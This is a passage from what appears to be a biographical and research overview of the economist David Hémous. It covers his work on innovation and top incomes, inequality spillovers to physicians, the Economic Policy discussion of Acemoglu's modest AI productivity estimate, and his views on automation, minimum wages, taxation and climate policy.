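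*Innovation and Top Income Inequality*, a 2016 manuscript, followed states over time and measured innovation by patents and by how often later patents cited them. To separate cause from correlation, it used data on membership of the Senate's appropriations committee, which helps decide where federal money goes. A state can gain research funding when its senator joins the committee, even if nothing else about its economy has changed. The link between innovation and top incomes held up in this test, but it was temporary and was weaker in states with more lobbying.

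Innovation had no clear link with broader measures of inequality, so the study cannot explain gaps such as the one between engineers and packers. An early draft, *Innovation and Top Income Inequality* (2015), attributed only about 17% of the rise in the top 1%'s share of income between 1975 and 2010 to innovation. Most of the growth in top incomes went to financiers, lawyers and managers, although some of them work with innovative firms.

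The evidence on mobility is weaker because it compares different places at one point in time, and those places differ in many ways besides patenting. In areas with more patents, especially patents by newcomers, children from the poorest fifth of families were more likely to reach the richest fifth. VoxEU's *Innovation income inequality and social mobility* compares California, the most innovative state, with Alabama, the least innovative. California has both a higher top 1% income share and more mobility.

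### How inequality spreads between occupations

Incomes have also become more unequal among doctors, which innovation does not directly explain. Gottlieb, Hémous and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Spillover Effects of Top Income Inequality* that this happened because their patients' incomes became more unequal. A doctor can treat only so many patients, and a patient cannot replace one excellent surgeon with two mediocre ones. When the richest patients get richer, they therefore bid up the best doctors' fees.

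The researchers tested this in 50 American labor markets between 1980 and 2012. They measured inequality within the top 10% as the average of ln(x / x_min), where x is a person's income and x_min is the lowest income in that group. Nationally, this measure rose from 0.34 to 0.42. In 1980, someone at the 98th percentile earned 1.7 times as much as someone at the 90th, and by 2012 they earned 2.0 times as much.

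Local deregulation or tax changes could raise inequality among doctors and their patients at the same time, so the researchers predicted inequality in each area from its 1980 mix of occupations and later national trends within those occupations. When the inequality measure rose by 0.10 among other people in an area, it rose by about 0.23 among physicians and among dentists, and by 0.17 among real estate agents. The researchers found no clear effect on engineers or managers, who mostly do not sell personal services to local customers.

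The method still assumes that the 1980 mix of occupations did not affect income inequality among doctors in some other way. For example, if doctors in areas with many bankers later had better access to credit, the estimates would be biased. Gottlieb and colleagues got similar results for physicians when they left out financial managers. A separate test based on financial deregulation also supported the effect for physicians and dentists, but not for real estate agents.

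Hémous and his coauthors then fitted a model to incomes in New York State. In the model, the top 1%'s share of all income in the top 10% rose by 8.1 percentage points between 1980 and 2012 with spillovers to doctors and by 7.0 points without them, so spillovers made the increase about 16% larger. The model takes the original rise in patients' incomes as given, so it can explain how inequality spreads but not why it began.

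## Public comment on AI, wages and policy

In April 2024, at a meeting of the journal *Economic Policy* in Brussels, Acemoglu presented a paper forecasting a modest gain to the American economy from AI. The programme lists Hémous and Benoît Cœuré, the head of the French competition authority, as the two panellists (Economic Policy, 2024). The journal published the final paper in its January 2025 issue, followed by a discussion from each panellist.

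### Acemoglu's calculation

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differed widely at the time. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7%. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculated that it would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. His formula is:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which weights a saving in one part of the economy by the size of that part. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy gains 0.2%.

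Acemoglu built up the two inputs from other researchers' results.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of about 19,000 work tasks |
| Part of these that AI can profitably do within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| **Share of tasks affected** | **4.6%** | 20% × 23% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | Two experiments |
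| Labor share in the exposed industries | 53.5% | American national accounts |
| **Average cost saving** | **14.4%** | 27% × 53.5% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | 4.6% × 14.4% |

In one of the two experiments, office workers with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14% faster. Acemoglu averaged the two results. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster, because that task was unusually well suited to the AI tool. With that experiment included, the TFP gain would be 0.89%.

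Acemoglu considers even the 0.66% estimate of the TFP gain too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. These have a clear measure of success, while diagnosing a patient or advising a client often does not. He classified about a quarter of the exposed work as hard in this sense and assumed that AI would save only 7% of labor costs there, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%. He acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, since firms have automated little of this work so far.

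In the main estimates, GDP would rise by about 0.9–1.2%, which is more than TFP would, because firms would also invest in more equipment. But Acemoglu warns that GDP can overstate the benefit if people use AI for manipulative advertising, addictive social media or cyberattacks. In a very speculative example, AI raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by as much as a 0.72% cut in consumption would.

The estimate changed slightly between the meeting and publication. In April 2024, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* quoted an upper limit of 0.71% from the draft.

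### The uncertainties Hémous raised

Hémous's comments appeared as *David Hémous discussion of: The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). According to the abstract, he calls for realistic predictions of AI's short-term effects and raises three uncertainties: how fast AI will spread, how much it will improve tasks that machines already do, and whether it will change how the economy produces new ideas. The method for estimating AI's effects on TFP, output and welfare is Acemoglu's, although the abstract's wording suggests that Hémous devised it.

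The abstract gives no figures for the three uncertainties, but Acemoglu's paper makes clear how much depends on each.

The 23% in the calculation is the share of exposed tasks for which firms will use AI within ten years, so it depends on how fast AI spreads. Acemoglu took this figure from research on computer vision and applied it to all AI because he had no equivalent figure for other kinds. If firms used AI for every exposed task within ten years and saved the same amount on each, the TFP gain would be 2.9%. If they used it for half as many tasks as he assumes, the gain would be 0.33%. Acemoglu thinks adoption is more likely to fall short of his assumption than to exceed it. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms usually have to reorganize before a new technology pays off.

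The calculation leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do. For example, AI could improve the software a company already uses to detect intruders on its network, without replacing anyone. Acemoglu ignores such gains because generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. But if machines already did work worth 5% of GDP and AI made that work 10% cheaper, TFP would rise by another 0.5%, nearly doubling his estimate.

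The third uncertainty concerns the innovation production function, the relationship between the resources put into research and the new ideas it produces. Better research methods can raise productivity year after year, whereas making a task cheaper raises it only once. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth through new inventions, the gain after ten years would be about 1%, more than Acemoglu's whole estimate. Acemoglu mentions AI's successes in predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, but leaves this effect out because he thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years.

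In their 2021 review, Hémous and Olsen had briefly considered the explosive growth that could follow if machines took over research. The abstract does not indicate how likely Hémous thinks such a change is, or whether he considers 0.66% too low.

### Cœuré's comments

On the panel, Cœuré asked what could make the gain even smaller. In his written comments on the paper, Cœuré (2024) called the estimate reasonable and conservative, but said it depended on the AI industry continuing to innovate and on firms across the economy adopting its products.

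He saw weak competition as a threat to both. A few large technology companies already controlled much of the data, computing power and cloud services that developers need to build language models. He noted that established companies rarely control a potentially disruptive technology so early. These technology companies could use their position to keep out new competitors, or make it expensive for customers to switch to another AI provider, which would slow adoption.

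Cœuré was more optimistic about the market for AI services built on these models. Running a model costs far less than training one, and hospitals and factories need different data, so there may be room for many specialized providers. But he worried that exclusive deals between AI companies and owners of data, such as newspaper publishers, would shut out newcomers.

Both discussants therefore treated the spread of AI as uncertain, and Cœuré gave specific reasons why it might be slow. The other two points in Hémous's abstract concern possible gains that Acemoglu counts as zero, so they could raise the estimate only if AI turns out to help.

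### The estimate in 2026

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over ten years and said that huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). AI had improved enormously since the experiments he relied on, one of which gave people ChatGPT-3.5 for writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. The savings in those experiments are therefore a less reliable guide to the whole decade, although better models do not automatically raise productivity across the economy.

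### Jobs and skilled work

Hémous ended his inaugural lecture at the University of Zurich in September 2017 by asking whether AI would automate some high-skill tasks, according to the UBS Center's *Innovation and inequalities*. Setty raised the same question a year later in his objection to Hémous and Olsen's model.

In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu suggests that AI will affect a broader range of workers than robots did. He therefore expects it to increase wage inequality less than earlier automation did, but found no evidence that AI will reduce it. He also expects income from capital to grow relative to income from work.

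AI could widen the wage gap between high-skill and low-skill workers even if it helps low-skill workers most. If it speeds up simple work that both groups do, the price of that work may fall so much that firms need fewer people for it. High-skill workers then move to complex work, and some low-skill workers have to compete with them there, at a greater disadvantage. Low-skill workers' relative wages fall even though AI has made them more productive at their old jobs.

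Hémous gave his views on jobs in *Automatisation*, an interview with Alain Bloëdt (2018) for the winter 2018–2019 issue of *The Progressive Post*. He described automation as a gradual process that had been going on for 30 or 40 years, and doubted forecasts of mass unemployment within 20 years. He said truck drivers would not all lose their jobs tomorrow. But he expected some people to lose out, and said automation could also reach skilled professions such as journalism and teaching.

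He told Bloëdt that "we need to protect workers more than jobs", which means helping people move to other industries instead of preserving their old jobs. He wanted better access to training, which he said governments talked about a lot but did little to provide. For people harmed by automation, he suggested redistribution through taxes and new forms of support, such as a universal income or a portfolio of shares at age 18. He thought taxes and transfers could offset the rise in inequality, at least in Europe.

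These remarks are about the technology of 2018, so they do not show what Hémous thinks of the risk of unemployment from today's AI. In a June 2026 note, the French Treasury described AI's effect on total employment so far as relatively small (Direction générale du Trésor, 2026).

Hémous does not appear to have made any public statement on AI safety or existential risk.

### Minimum wages and research on AI

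The University of Zurich publicized the study of automation patents in a press release on 25 February 2025, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*. The release lists Hémous as an associate professor, so he was promoted to full professor later.

In the release, Hémous says that higher wages for low-skilled workers encourage firms to invest in developing automation technology to cut production costs. He adds that minimum wages and Germany's Hartz reforms show how labor market policy shapes these incentives and affects long-term economic growth. The patent study supports his point about incentives but did not measure the effect on growth.

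The release also makes the effect of minimum wages look larger than the study does. Under a heading about minimum wages, it reports that a 1% wage increase leads to 2–5% more innovation. That range is for low-skill wages in general, while the study's main estimates for minimum wages are around 2%. The release also doesn't mention that more automation patents could be good or bad for the workers whose pay a minimum wage is meant to raise. Hémous had presented that as the open question in his 2019 interview with Krenk.

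Hémous and his coauthors call in the release for research on whether rising high-skill wages influence the development of recent automation technologies such as AI. Their results do not settle the question. Higher pay for skilled workers discourages factory automation, but it could encourage the development of AI that writes software or drafts contracts, because such AI is more valuable when programmers and lawyers are expensive. If so, the growth in high-skill wages that Hémous and Olsen's model predicts would encourage firms to develop AI that replaces skilled workers.

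### Taxes on top incomes

Hémous discussed the policy side of his research on top incomes in *Innovation Enriches the 1%, While Increasing Social Mobility*, an undated article on INSEAD's website INSEAD Knowledge. He wrote that innovation accounted for 22% of the rise in top income inequality in California, compared with about 17% nationally. He argued that the true shares could be higher because profits from an invention often go to people in other states.

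According to the article, an invention benefits the top 1% for only about six years, by which time competitors have imitated or surpassed it. Much of the money comes from people just below the top 1%, not from the poor. This would explain why innovation widens the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles without clearly affecting broader measures of inequality.

Hémous distinguished between inventions by new firms and those by established ones. Only inventions by new firms were associated with higher social mobility, and the link was much weaker where industries spent heavily on lobbying. He suggested that governments could consider this difference when taxing income from capital, for instance by looking at a company's size and age. A tax break for young innovative companies would then reward the inventors most likely to challenge established owners.

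He stressed that the study itself contains no specific policy recommendations. His caution is justified, because places with many new firms may also have better schools or more jobs, and a tax break would not necessarily produce either.

### Climate policy

Hémous has been more definite about climate policy. In his December 2015 interview with the UBS Center, he said that the two ways to cut carbon emissions were to produce less or to develop clean technologies, and that only the second was compatible with high long-term growth. He named research subsidies and carbon taxes as possible policies and said that it was not too late, because inventors respond to incentives.

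Three years later he put more emphasis on the cost, telling Bloëdt that it was wrong to think green growth costs nothing, because if clean technology were already profitable, firms would be investing in it anyway. He thought the cost was probably justified and that an economy could switch to carbon-free energy over 50 years and still grow. Automation could help by making solar panels cheaper. He was not worried that the world would soon run out of oil or metals, because known reserves had grown as people learned to exploit more of them.

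By July 2025, he saw much more interest in the subject among economists. In UBS Center's *The role of green innovation in shaping future economies* (2025), he said research on technology and inequality had grown in a similar way to research on climate change. He recalled that climate change was once mainly a topic for environmental specialists, before "environmental macroeconomics" existed as a field, and said many leading economists now publish on it.
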